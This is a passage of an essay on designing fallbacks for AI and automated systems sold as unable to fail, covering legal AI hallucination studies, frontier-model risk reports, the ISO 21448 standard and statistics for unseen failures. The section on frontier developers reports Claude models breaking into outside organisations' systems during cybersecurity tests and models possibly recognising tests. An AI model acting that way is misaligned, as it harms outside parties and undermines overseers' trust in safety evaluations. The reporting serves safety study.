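# Designing for residual failure in AI systems said to be unable to fail

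## What does it mean to say that an AI system cannot fail?

Companies that sell AI systems sometimes tell buyers that a product cannot make a certain kind of mistake, or that the chance of one is too small to worry about. An assurance claim is a statement like this, in which a developer or assessor asserts that a system is safe enough or will not fail in a given way. Some of these claims are true. A false one causes trouble when a buyer relies on it and leaves out safeguards, such as a way to stop the system or a way to keep working once it has stopped. Shipbuilders and power companies made that mistake long before software existed. Organisations that use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in real services must now decide whether to include such safeguards.

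Much of the vocabulary for discussing whether an AI system can fail comes from work on road vehicles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions of safety in the industry's standards. Under ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, safety means the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, a vehicle is safe if its risk after mitigation is acceptable. Both definitions allow some risk, so an engineer who calls a system safe concedes that it may fail. Saying that it "cannot fail" is a much stronger claim.

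The table applies the main terms to an invented case in which a hospital lets an AI agent check prescriptions and release drugs to the wards.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The agent can release ten times the right dose |
| Risk | The chance of harm combined with its severity | One such release every few years, with a life at stake |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after every planned safety measure | Wrong doses may still get past the dose limits and the pharmacist |
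| Residual failure | A harmful failure despite those measures, foreseen or not | A patient receives one of those doses |
| Assurance claim | A statement that a system is safe enough or will not fail in a given way | The vendor's brochure promises "no dosing errors" |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting | A file of trial results supports use on this hospital's adult wards |
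| Fallback | Anything that limits harm once the main system has failed | Each ward keeps antidotes |
| Override | A fallback by which a person or a separate mechanism stops, limits or takes over from the system | The pharmacist has a switch that halts every release |
| Egress | A fallback by which people leave the system's reach or carry on without it | The wards have paper forms, and staff who know how to use them |

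A hospital can have a way to override its AI agent but no way to keep working without it. A pharmacist who halts the agent at three in the morning still has to get drugs to the wards.

A system can fail without any part of it breaking. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though they work exactly as built.

### Four forms of the claim

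"It cannot fail" can mean four different things, and the evidence that would refute it depends on which one the speaker has in mind.

Taken literally, the claim that an AI system cannot fail means that it does not make errors. Casetext, for example, told customers that its legal assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" (LLRX, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, 2026). One confirmed error disproves a literal claim, but no number of correct results can prove it, since the next query may produce an error.

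A more modest, probabilistic claim is that errors happen, but hardly ever. Mike Dahn, head of product management for the legal database Westlaw, said in 2024 that its technology reduced false answers "to nearly zero". A single error does not refute that claim. Someone has to measure the error rate on the sort of questions that users ask and find it clearly higher than the vendor said. Because "nearly zero" does not specify a number, the vendor and its critics can argue indefinitely about whether 2% would qualify. An error rate of one in 10,000 queries sounds negligible, but a service that handles 100,000 queries a day will produce about ten errors daily.

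The definitional form is harder to test, because it protects the product's record by reclassifying whatever went wrong. Koopman and Widen recount a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the victim underneath. The operator tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen disagree, arguing that a vehicle that has just struck someone should not move until it has established where that person is. More incidents will not refute a definitional claim, since the company can classify each one as misuse or an edge case. Refuting it takes either written definitions of failure and intended use, fixed beforehand, and a count of the failures that meet them, or evidence that the vendor advertises a use it later excludes.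 UL 4600 leaves some room for this reclassification, because the people who write the safety case also define "safe" in it.

The last kind of claim rests on a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. A mistake in the proof would refute the claim, as would a harm that the specification permits or a real-world condition that breaks one of the proof's assumptions. Suppose the hospital's vendor proves that the agent never exceeds the maximum dose in its table, but the table gives the adult limit for a drug that children also take. A child could then get an overdose even though the proof is sound. Koopman and Widen see a similar assumption in ISO 26262, whose approach implies that a system that perfectly carries out its design intent will be safe.

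### A tested case: legal research tools

The first three forms all appeared in a dispute over AI tools for lawyers. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, sometimes produce false statements in fluent, confident prose, called hallucinations. Invented court cases are the most notorious example, and judges have sanctioned lawyers who cited them in filings. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States, and in 2023 both began to promote a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents, then gives them to the language model with the question, so that the model can draw on their text as well as on what it retained from training. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

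Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 legal questions. The team, from Stanford and Yale, registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before the evaluation, so that nobody could later pick questions because they had produced failures. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice. Seventy depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for plain facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put each question to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research) and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without a legal database.

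They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations. To check the grading, another grader who had not seen the original grades regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85% of them.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but gave incomplete answers to 62%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. For Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI, both Thomson Reuters products, this was largely because they answered fewer questions. When they did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

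Many of the errors involved real cases. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI described one and cited a genuine decision by another judge. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the case exists. Magesh and colleagues object that, by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also pass. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that evaluations should test whether the authority supports the proposition in that jurisdiction and at that date.

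The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused several requests for access, according to a statement from the Stanford group in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). The company then objected, in *AI on Trial*, that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for questions about primary law (statutes and court decisions), which it had not designed the product to answer. This definitional defence had some force because, as LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out, Dahn's "nearly zero" referred to the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested. Thomson Reuters then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

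In his next reply, published by Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers bring, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. He added that a notice on the tool's home page had warned of inaccuracies since launch. Ninety per cent may be good enough for a research aid, but it leaves roughly one answer in ten inaccurate. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that "linked" meant a user could open the citation and review it. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company also used the study to advertise that its product had answered accurately at more than three times the rate of its rival's.

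Dahn has a point about the everyday error rate. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, and they state that their figures are not an unbiased estimate of how often the tools fail in ordinary use. The study refutes the literal claim, but it is only a rough guide to the probabilistic one, and only for the products as they stood in spring 2024.

Those products have changed, and LLRX calls the 2024 figures outdated and today's tools much better. Later tests used different tasks, so nobody can read a trend off them:

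- Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, put 1,647 yes-or-no questions on state unemployment insurance law to the two vendors' tools for comparing state laws. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%; answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, which forced the testers to cut background from the questions. The winner, at 83%, was a tool that some of the authors had helped to develop.
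- The testing company Vals AI compared three other legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers. The AI products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.
- Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems that pair a search method with a general language model. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted statement.

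The Vals result is the most favourable to AI, but even there about one answer in five was wrong, so a tool that beats the average lawyer can still need checking.

Most vendors have dropped the strong wording. LLRX found that LexisNexis changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 post. Harvey, a competitor, seems never to have made the promise and published its own hallucination rate. By then some customers had relied on the old language. One lawyer told a court that they had relied on Lexis+ AI because of the platform's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy", and was fined $3,500. The lawyer had not taken the simple precaution of reading the cited cases before filing.

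Newer tools have not removed the need for it. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with CoCounsel, although the authorities cited were real. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers AI tools of every kind, so its count does not measure how often the specialist products fail.

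### What frontier developers say about their own models

The legal vendors' slogans do not come from the companies that build frontier models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model "made safe for general use". But in the same announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that releasing such a capable model "comes with risks" and describes the safeguards that "safe" depends on, such as sending requests on some topics to a less capable model.

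The company's technical documents are more guarded. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment here means roughly that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. If the models were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

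In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the models' pre-release tests, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also hedged, writing that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

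These are probabilistic claims in words instead of numbers, and none of them is a claim that failure is impossible. They come from one developer and one assessor, and OpenAI and Google may word their assessments differently.

People who use the model may still take "low risk" to mean "no need to plan." But the rating already depends on safeguards. Anthropic's argument includes separate claims that harm is likely to be mitigated, and the report describes the monitoring and blocking measures that support those claims. Dropping those measures because the risk is rated "low" would remove part of the basis for the rating.

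The rating covers only catastrophic harm from misalignment, so a hospital cannot infer from it how often an agent built on the model will release the wrong dose. The rating can also change. Anthropic raised it after disclosing that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one break-in to January, but Anthropic identified it only in August, so the higher rating came months after the behaviour.

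Even an accurate "low" settles only part of the matter, because probability is one component of risk and severity is the other. On a simple expected-cost view, a fallback is worth building when

p × L × s > c

where p is the yearly chance of the failure, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss that the fallback would prevent, and c the fallback's yearly cost. If the chance is one in a thousand, the loss $100 million and the share one half, a fallback is worth up to $50,000 a year. A hospital that knows only that p is low still has to find out the other three.

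## How does SOTIF treat dangers that nobody has identified?

The comparison of costs requires a value for p, and nobody can estimate the chance of a particular failure that nobody has thought of. Carmakers faced this problem when they began to sell vehicles that interpret the road through cameras, radar and software. The industry responded with ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, under which engineers search for dangerous situations, fix the ones they find, and then estimate from tests how much risk the undiscovered ones pose.

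### Why a standard for faults was not enough

Under ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctions, engineers score each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (whether the people involved can avoid the harm). Together, these scores determine how strict the development process must be.

ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448 that this method assumes the intended function is safe, a point Koopman and Widen also make. That assumption is reasonable for a brake light, but much less so for software that has to recognise a pedestrian in the rain. Such software may misperceive its surroundings, cope badly with changes in weather or sensor input, or make decisions that people do not expect. ISO adds that these problems matter particularly in systems that use machine learning.

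ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can require different responses to the same hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, it offers the feature where it should not, and the car may leave its lane and hit something. The team judged that this could cause severe injuries and that drivers could not always prevent it, but that exposure was low. Under ISO 26262, that combination falls below the threshold for special safety requirements. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of the initial screening, so the developer must assess the remaining risk even though the severity and controllability scores are the same.

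### From specification to standard

Work on the new standard started in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023). ISO published the first result, a 54-page specification, in January 2019 (ISO, 2019). ISO aimed it mainly at emergency braking and at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human driver has to watch the road throughout. The industry's scale runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation everywhere).

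ISO (2021) put a draft of the full standard to a vote between January and April of that year. ISO published the final 181-page text in June 2022. It covers levels 1 to 5, explains more clearly how hazards arise, and adds a clause on what manufacturers must do once customers are using the system.

ISO 21448 is voluntary, but some regulations rely on it. Putze and colleagues note that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. Under German rules on autonomous driving, compliance with it counts as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

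ISO plans to replace the 2022 text with a second edition. The project began in October 2025, according to *ISO/AWI 21448*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. In July 2026 ISO began studying a working draft, and its published scope is unchanged.

In December 2024 ISO published a companion specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both older standards to a vehicle's AI components but leaves hazard analysis to those standards. It adds guidance on topics including training data, testing AI models, and using the results to argue that a component is safe. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as engine-tuning software that does not need to interpret the road. In the introduction, ISO (2024) concedes that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk, so each project has to make its own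 argument. In October 2026 ISO registered work on a multi-part standard for AI safety in vehicles.

### How a misread sign can injure someone

ISO illustrates its account of causes with an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The table adds some details to show how the error leads to an injury.

| Link in the chain | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
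| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification, or a limit of performance, that can lead to hazardous behaviour | The software sometimes confuses signs with vehicles |
| Triggering condition | The circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour | A large sign stands straight ahead where the road bends |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle does that creates the danger | The car brakes hard on an empty road |
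| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A car behind could run into it |
| Hazardous event | The hazard occurs in conditions where it can do harm | Another car is following closely |
| Harm | Physical injury or damage to health | The driver behind cannot stop, and someone suffers a neck injury |

This is a performance insufficiency, because the engineers specified the right behaviour but the software could not deliver it. If they had left an unusual type of sign out of the specification, it would be an insufficiency of specification.

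The danger of an error also depends on how long it lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a detector can safely miss an obstacle in a single camera frame, since the car can brake a little harder a moment later, but the same error over many frames may cause a crash. Their paper adds such sequences of errors to ISO's model, which has no term for them.

Developers can know one link of this chain but not another. They may know from tests that the software misclassifies one sign in 10,000, but not which sign, on which bend, will make the car brake. ISO therefore allows for insufficiencies that are still unknown at a given point in a system's life.

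### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about a scenario and whether the system behaves dangerously in it.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: the car passes an ordinary sign without braking | Area 4: the car would also pass a new design of sign, but nobody has tried it |
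| **Hazardous** | Area 2: the sign on the bend makes the car brake | Area 3: a sign on the back of a lorry would make the car brake, and nobody has thought of it |

SOTIF places unknown hazardous scenarios in Area 3. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), an account of the safety case for a pedestrian-braking system, describes how such a scenario becomes known when a test drive reveals it. The developers can then change the system so that it no longer reacts dangerously to it.

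The size of areas 2 and 3 is a poor guide to safety, although developers want both to shrink. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how badly it can hurt someone, so one undiscovered problem that arises on every wet night may be worse than a thousand very rare ones.

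ISO asks developers for evidence that the risk from area 3 is low enough, not for proof that the area is empty. Developers can examine the scenarios in area 2 one by one, but for area 3 they have to rely on statistics from testing. A manufacturer that follows the standard therefore accepts that its vehicles may behave dangerously in ways it has not discovered.

### The process, clause by clause

ISO sets out the work in clauses 5 to 13. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises these clauses and applies the main steps to an emergency braking system like the one in the road-sign example.

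The team first writes down what the system should do and where (clause 5). The conditions specified for its use, such as motorways in dry weather, are called its operational design domain.

The team then looks for hazards (clause 6), including hazards outside that domain. It may set a hazard aside if evidence shows that the hazard cannot injure anyone or that people can generally control it. Unintended braking meets neither condition, since a driver close behind may be unable to stop. The team therefore needs an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable. The criterion might require the new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, or to prevent more harm than it causes. It might instead require the manufacturer to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

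The criterion can be something other than an accident rate. For a lane-keeping system that sometimes tugs at the steering when it should not, ISO suggests comparing the tug with a gust of side wind, which drivers can already handle. Any criterion rests on a value judgement, because ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context by "valid societal moral concepts".

Next, the engineers search for causes (clause 7), drawing on expert knowledge, accident data and field experience. Before they move on, they must show that the estimated risk is below the criterion and that no known scenario puts particular road users at unreasonable risk. A car with an excellent average record would still not meet the second condition if it regularly failed to detect people in wheelchairs. If the risk is too high, they modify the system (clause 8) and repeat the analysis.

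Once the design looks acceptable, the team plans its tests (clause 9) and translates each acceptance criterion into one or more validation targets. If the criterion is one accident per so many kilometres, the validation target might be an endurance run of a given length with no unintended braking. Targets for individual components are harder, because a sensor that meets its target in sunshine may miss it in fog. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with laser sensors, finds no earlier research on whether a SOTIF target met under one condition is also met under another.

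Tests of known scenarios (clause 10) cover the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and steering, and the complete vehicle. The search for unknown scenarios (clause 11) is more open-ended. Engineers can vary the details of a scenario, systematically or at random, drive on public roads to find new ones, or run long tests with a whole fleet. Together, the tests must represent the situations that the vehicle may meet, and the team has to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criterion.

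Reviewers then examine the evidence and recommend for or against release (clause 12). Before release, the manufacturer must also set up a process for monitoring the vehicles in use (clause 13), because new hazards may emerge and traffic rules may change. Reichenbächer and colleagues give examples of events an on-board recorder can capture, including a driver taking over unexpectedly and a car bringing itself to a stop. These records are a good source of unknown scenarios because no test team chose the situations, but by then customers are exposed to the danger.

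The standard leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom. Putze and colleagues found that "shall", the word that marks a binding requirement, appears only in the objectives of each clause, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require anyone to quantify risk. A manufacturer may evaluate all of the risk qualitatively.

### How far must a car drive without a failure?

A manufacturer that chooses a numerical criterion can work out how much testing it needs. Suppose it will accept one injury from unintended braking per 100 million miles. To be cautious, it assumes that every instance of unintended braking injures someone, so λ, the accepted rate of unintended braking, is also one per 100 million miles. It hopes to see none during the test.

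If events occur at random at rate λ, the chance of seeing none over a distance d is

P(no events) = e^(−λd)

The manufacturer wants that chance to be small for a car that is no better than the limit. For a confidence level C, it has to be at most 1 − C:

e^(−λd) ≤ 1 − C

Solving for d gives the test distance in ISO's annex:

d ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95% confidence that unintended braking happens no more than once per 100 million miles on average, the car has to cover about 300 million miles without any, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need nearly 14 years.

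The 95% is how often the test would fail a car whose rate of unintended braking is exactly the accepted one. Such a car would brake unintentionally three times in 300 million miles on average, so it would have about a 5% chance of covering that distance without an event. The 95% is not the probability that a car which passes is safe, and a clean record does not show that the rate is zero.

If the car brakes for no reason, even at mile 299 million, it fails the test. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the manufacturer cannot extend the drive until the average improves, because that would give bad systems extra chances to pass. It has to modify the system if the event was serious enough, and then start a new test. If the manufacturer had decided before the test to allow one such event, it would have needed to drive about 474 million miles.

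The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Events are independent, and the rate per mile stays constant. A software update halfway through may change the rate, in which case the earlier miles describe a different car.
- The test miles resemble those that customers will drive. A clean record from a desert in summer is weak evidence about snow.
- Somebody notices and records every event.

Manufacturers can shorten the test because most unintended braking hurts nobody. Suppose another car is close behind in one case out of five, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one out of ten of those cases, and half of those collisions injure someone. Then one unintended braking in 100 causes an injury (1/5 × 1/10 × 1/2). The manufacturer can therefore accept one unintended braking per million miles, so the test shrinks to 3 million miles, or about seven weeks for the same fleet.

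The saving holds only if the three fractions are accurate. In its example, ISO takes them as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that the fractions depend on the system under test, since even a preference for motorway routes changes the traffic around the car. If the true figure is one injury in 20 events rather than the assumed one in 100, a car that just meets the new limit will injure people five times as often as the manufacturer meant to allow.

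### Where fallbacks come in

Even a successful test leaves residual risk, and the standard provides for several kinds of fallback. Clause 8 includes two of them among its measures for reducing risk. One is functional restriction, which limits what the system may do or when it may operate, for instance by switching it off in heavy rain. The other is handing over authority, usually to the driver.

Restrictions make a system less useful, so they are worth setting carefully. *When and How Severely* (2026) tests how much sensor noise driving models tolerate when turning camera images and language into decisions. A single noise limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario, combined with a cap on the share of failures that are severe.

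The level of automation determines who must act when the system cannot cope. At levels 1 and 2, the driver must act. At level 3, the task falls to a "fallback-ready user", who may do something else during the journey but must be able to take over within a time that suits that activity. At levels 4 and 5, the system must manage by itself. Every level has a fallback, even level 5, at which the car should be able to drive anywhere.

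A common outcome is the minimal risk condition, the state a vehicle adopts when it cannot complete its trip, such as a stop at the roadside. As the name implies, some risk may remain. A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian underneath it while pulling over. ISO's definition also covers only the state of the vehicle, but a passenger whose car has stopped beside a motorway still has to get away from there.

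These fallbacks can help in scenarios that nobody foresaw, because a person or the system only has to notice that something is going wrong, without anyone having identified the cause. Abbaspour and colleagues sketch one such fallback for the hands-off feature. At least five times a second, the software calculates how confident it is that the car is on a suitable road. If the score falls below 0.80, the system has a tenth of a second to alert the driver and begin slowing the car. Fog, a faulty map or a problem no engineer has imagined could lower the score.

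A check on the software's confidence would not catch its confident errors. In the road-sign example, the software may assign high confidence to a vehicle ahead. The driver can see that the road is empty, but may not react in time.

The order of the process creates another gap, because a manufacturer whose first design already meets the acceptance criterion does not need to apply clause 8. Underestimating the main system's risk can therefore also remove the reason to add a restriction or a handover. Monitoring under clause 13 is still required, but it may reveal the mistake only after someone has been hurt.

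### Overconfidence, misuse and exclusions

ISO notes that misuse "can result from overconfidence in the performance of the system". In one of its examples, a driver falls asleep while using a motorway assistant that needs constant supervision. The sleeping driver cannot correct the car's error, though sleeping did not cause it. In another, a driver directly triggers dangerous behaviour by switching on a motorway function in a city, where the car fails to react to a stop sign.

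Manufacturers have to plan for both kinds if they are reasonably foreseeable. This makes it harder to protect a product's record by blaming the user, which is what the definitional form of "it cannot fail" does. A company that advertises a car as nearly infallible can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention.

The standard does not cover component faults, which fall under ISO 26262, or cyberattacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes "feature abuse" (deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use), hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor, and long-established functions such as airbags. Putze and colleagues point out that "harm" covers only injury to people, so damage to property does not count.

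Excluding attacks also limits what can be proved from the 300 million miles. The calculation treats dangerous events as independent accidents, but an attacker can deliberately look for a weakness and use it against thousands of cars on the same day.

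## Can tests or proofs show that the unknown remainder is negligible?

The 300-million-mile test puts a limit on how often a car brakes for no reason. To release the car under ISO 21448, the manufacturer must also argue that the dangerous scenarios it has not found add up to an acceptable risk. Critics of the standard doubt that anyone can do that before the car goes on sale.

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) points out that ISO gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for when few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. ISO lists 16 methods of evaluating residual risk, but *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) found that it offers no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. The paper also reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that the existing techniques did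 not meet the standard's requirements. The articles all date from before 2023, so newer tools may do better.

A defender of the standard can rightly say that the number of scenarios does not matter for a car that stays as it is. A test drive directly measures how often such a car behaves dangerously, whether ten weaknesses or ten thousand are to blame. But manufacturers repair the weaknesses that tests reveal, and the benefit of each repair depends heavily on how many weaknesses there are.

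### Why a billion test miles may change little

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. The first car's surprises are split equally among 100 kinds, and the second's among 100,000. Both cars drive a billion miles, and engineers fix every kind that turns up.

| | First car | Second car |
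|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Average appearances of each kind in a billion miles, if nobody fixes it | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds that never appear | Almost certainly none | About 99,000 |
| Average distance between surprises after the repairs | No surprises left, if every repair works | 1.01 million miles |

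The figures follow from the formula for the zero-failure test. The chance that a given kind of failure never appears is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, for the first car and e^(−0.01), or about 99%, for the second. The second car's engineers fix nearly 1,000 problems but make the car only about 1% better.

Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail. Each event is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they make up much of the risk. His numbers are invented, and on the slide about the real world he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. A sensor that detects any solid object might remove thousands of kinds at once, including some that nobody has seen.

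But better sensors would not help with every surprise. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman writes that many hard cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop and then drive on if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The car could detect the person, the pole and the sign perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Koopman adds that retraining may fail even when engineers know the problem, citing a March 2026 report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

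Koopman and Widen's main objection to ISO 21448 is based on the possibility of a heavy tail. The standard provides for repeated improvement and for hazards that emerge later, but the manufacturer must still reduce the risk to an acceptable level by the first release. The manufacturer therefore has to assume that it can make the specification complete enough by then. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a company might deal with every hazard it knows about and still be unable to afford the search for enough of the others.

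The best reply to the objection is that "complete enough" is weaker than "complete". A car that slows down for anything it cannot identify does not need a specification for every object on the road. Koopman and Widen accept that technical measures might keep a car acceptably safe despite a heavy tail. But the car's safety would then depend partly on a fallback, and the manufacturer would have to show that the fallback works in situations nobody has listed.

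### Estimating what nobody has seen

A manufacturer's test records can give it some idea of which of Koopman's cars it has. Testers have probably seen most of the surprises if the same few keep recurring, but many more probably remain if nearly every surprise is new.

The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, turns this idea into a number:

share of future observations that will be of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

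The reasoning behind the estimate is that if one observation were removed from the records, its kind would be new to someone who had only the rest only if that kind appears once in the full records. The estimate is the share of observations whose kind appears once.

Suppose a test fleet records 200 surprises in 200 million miles, and 30 of them are of kinds that appear only once. The estimate is then that 30/200, or 15%, of future surprises will be of kinds not yet seen. If engineers fix every kind they have seen, the rate should fall from one surprise per million miles to about one per 6.7 million. Koopman's second car would record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles if nobody fixed anything. About 990 of those would be of kinds that appeared only once, so the method would give the correct estimate of 99%.

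The result depends on how analysts sort the records. If they treat "sign on a lorry" and "sign on a bus" as one kind, the number of one-offs may fall from 30 to 10 and the estimate from 15% to 5%, although the car has not changed. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The researchers first sorted short recordings by activity, into 14 categories. When they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 categories, and the share of recordings in thinly covered ones rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They also found about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, but a sample that small, spread over that many codes, would probably give a high figure anyway.

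Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can estimate the unseen share with high relative accuracy for every possible distribution. They constructed pairs of distributions that sometimes produce identical samples although the unseen share is 40% larger in one, so no calculation based on the sample alone can tell them apart. The theorem guarantees only a tiny error, which does not show that practical estimates are far off. But they note that Good–Turing works well for heavy tails and can fail when rare kinds thin out quickly. Good–Turing is therefore better at showing that a lot remains undiscovered than at certifying that almost nothing does.

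Testers who have seen no failures have a different problem, because they have nothing to sort. For software, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) instead counts the paths that a program takes through its code. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs, records these paths. The next input can reveal a new kind of failure only if it makes the program do something new, so the estimated chance of new behaviour is a rough upper limit on the chance of finding a failure. Böhme tested the method on six programs for a total of 8.2 months of computing time and found reasonably low bias.

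*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) criticizes *STADS*, arguing that ecological statistics do not carry over to security flaws found by fuzzing, because the observations are not independent and testers often cannot tell whether two crashes have the same cause. Böhme's limit also applies only to inputs like those the fuzzer generates, so it does not predict what an attacker will try.

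### How long would the test have to be?

A manufacturer can also count failures without sorting them by kind, as in the zero-failure test. This works well for modest claims. To show with 95% confidence that a tool makes fewer than one error per 1,000 queries, a tester needs about 3,000 representative queries without an error.

Much stronger claims quickly become impractical. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a simple rule for an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is

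t₀ / (t₀ + t)

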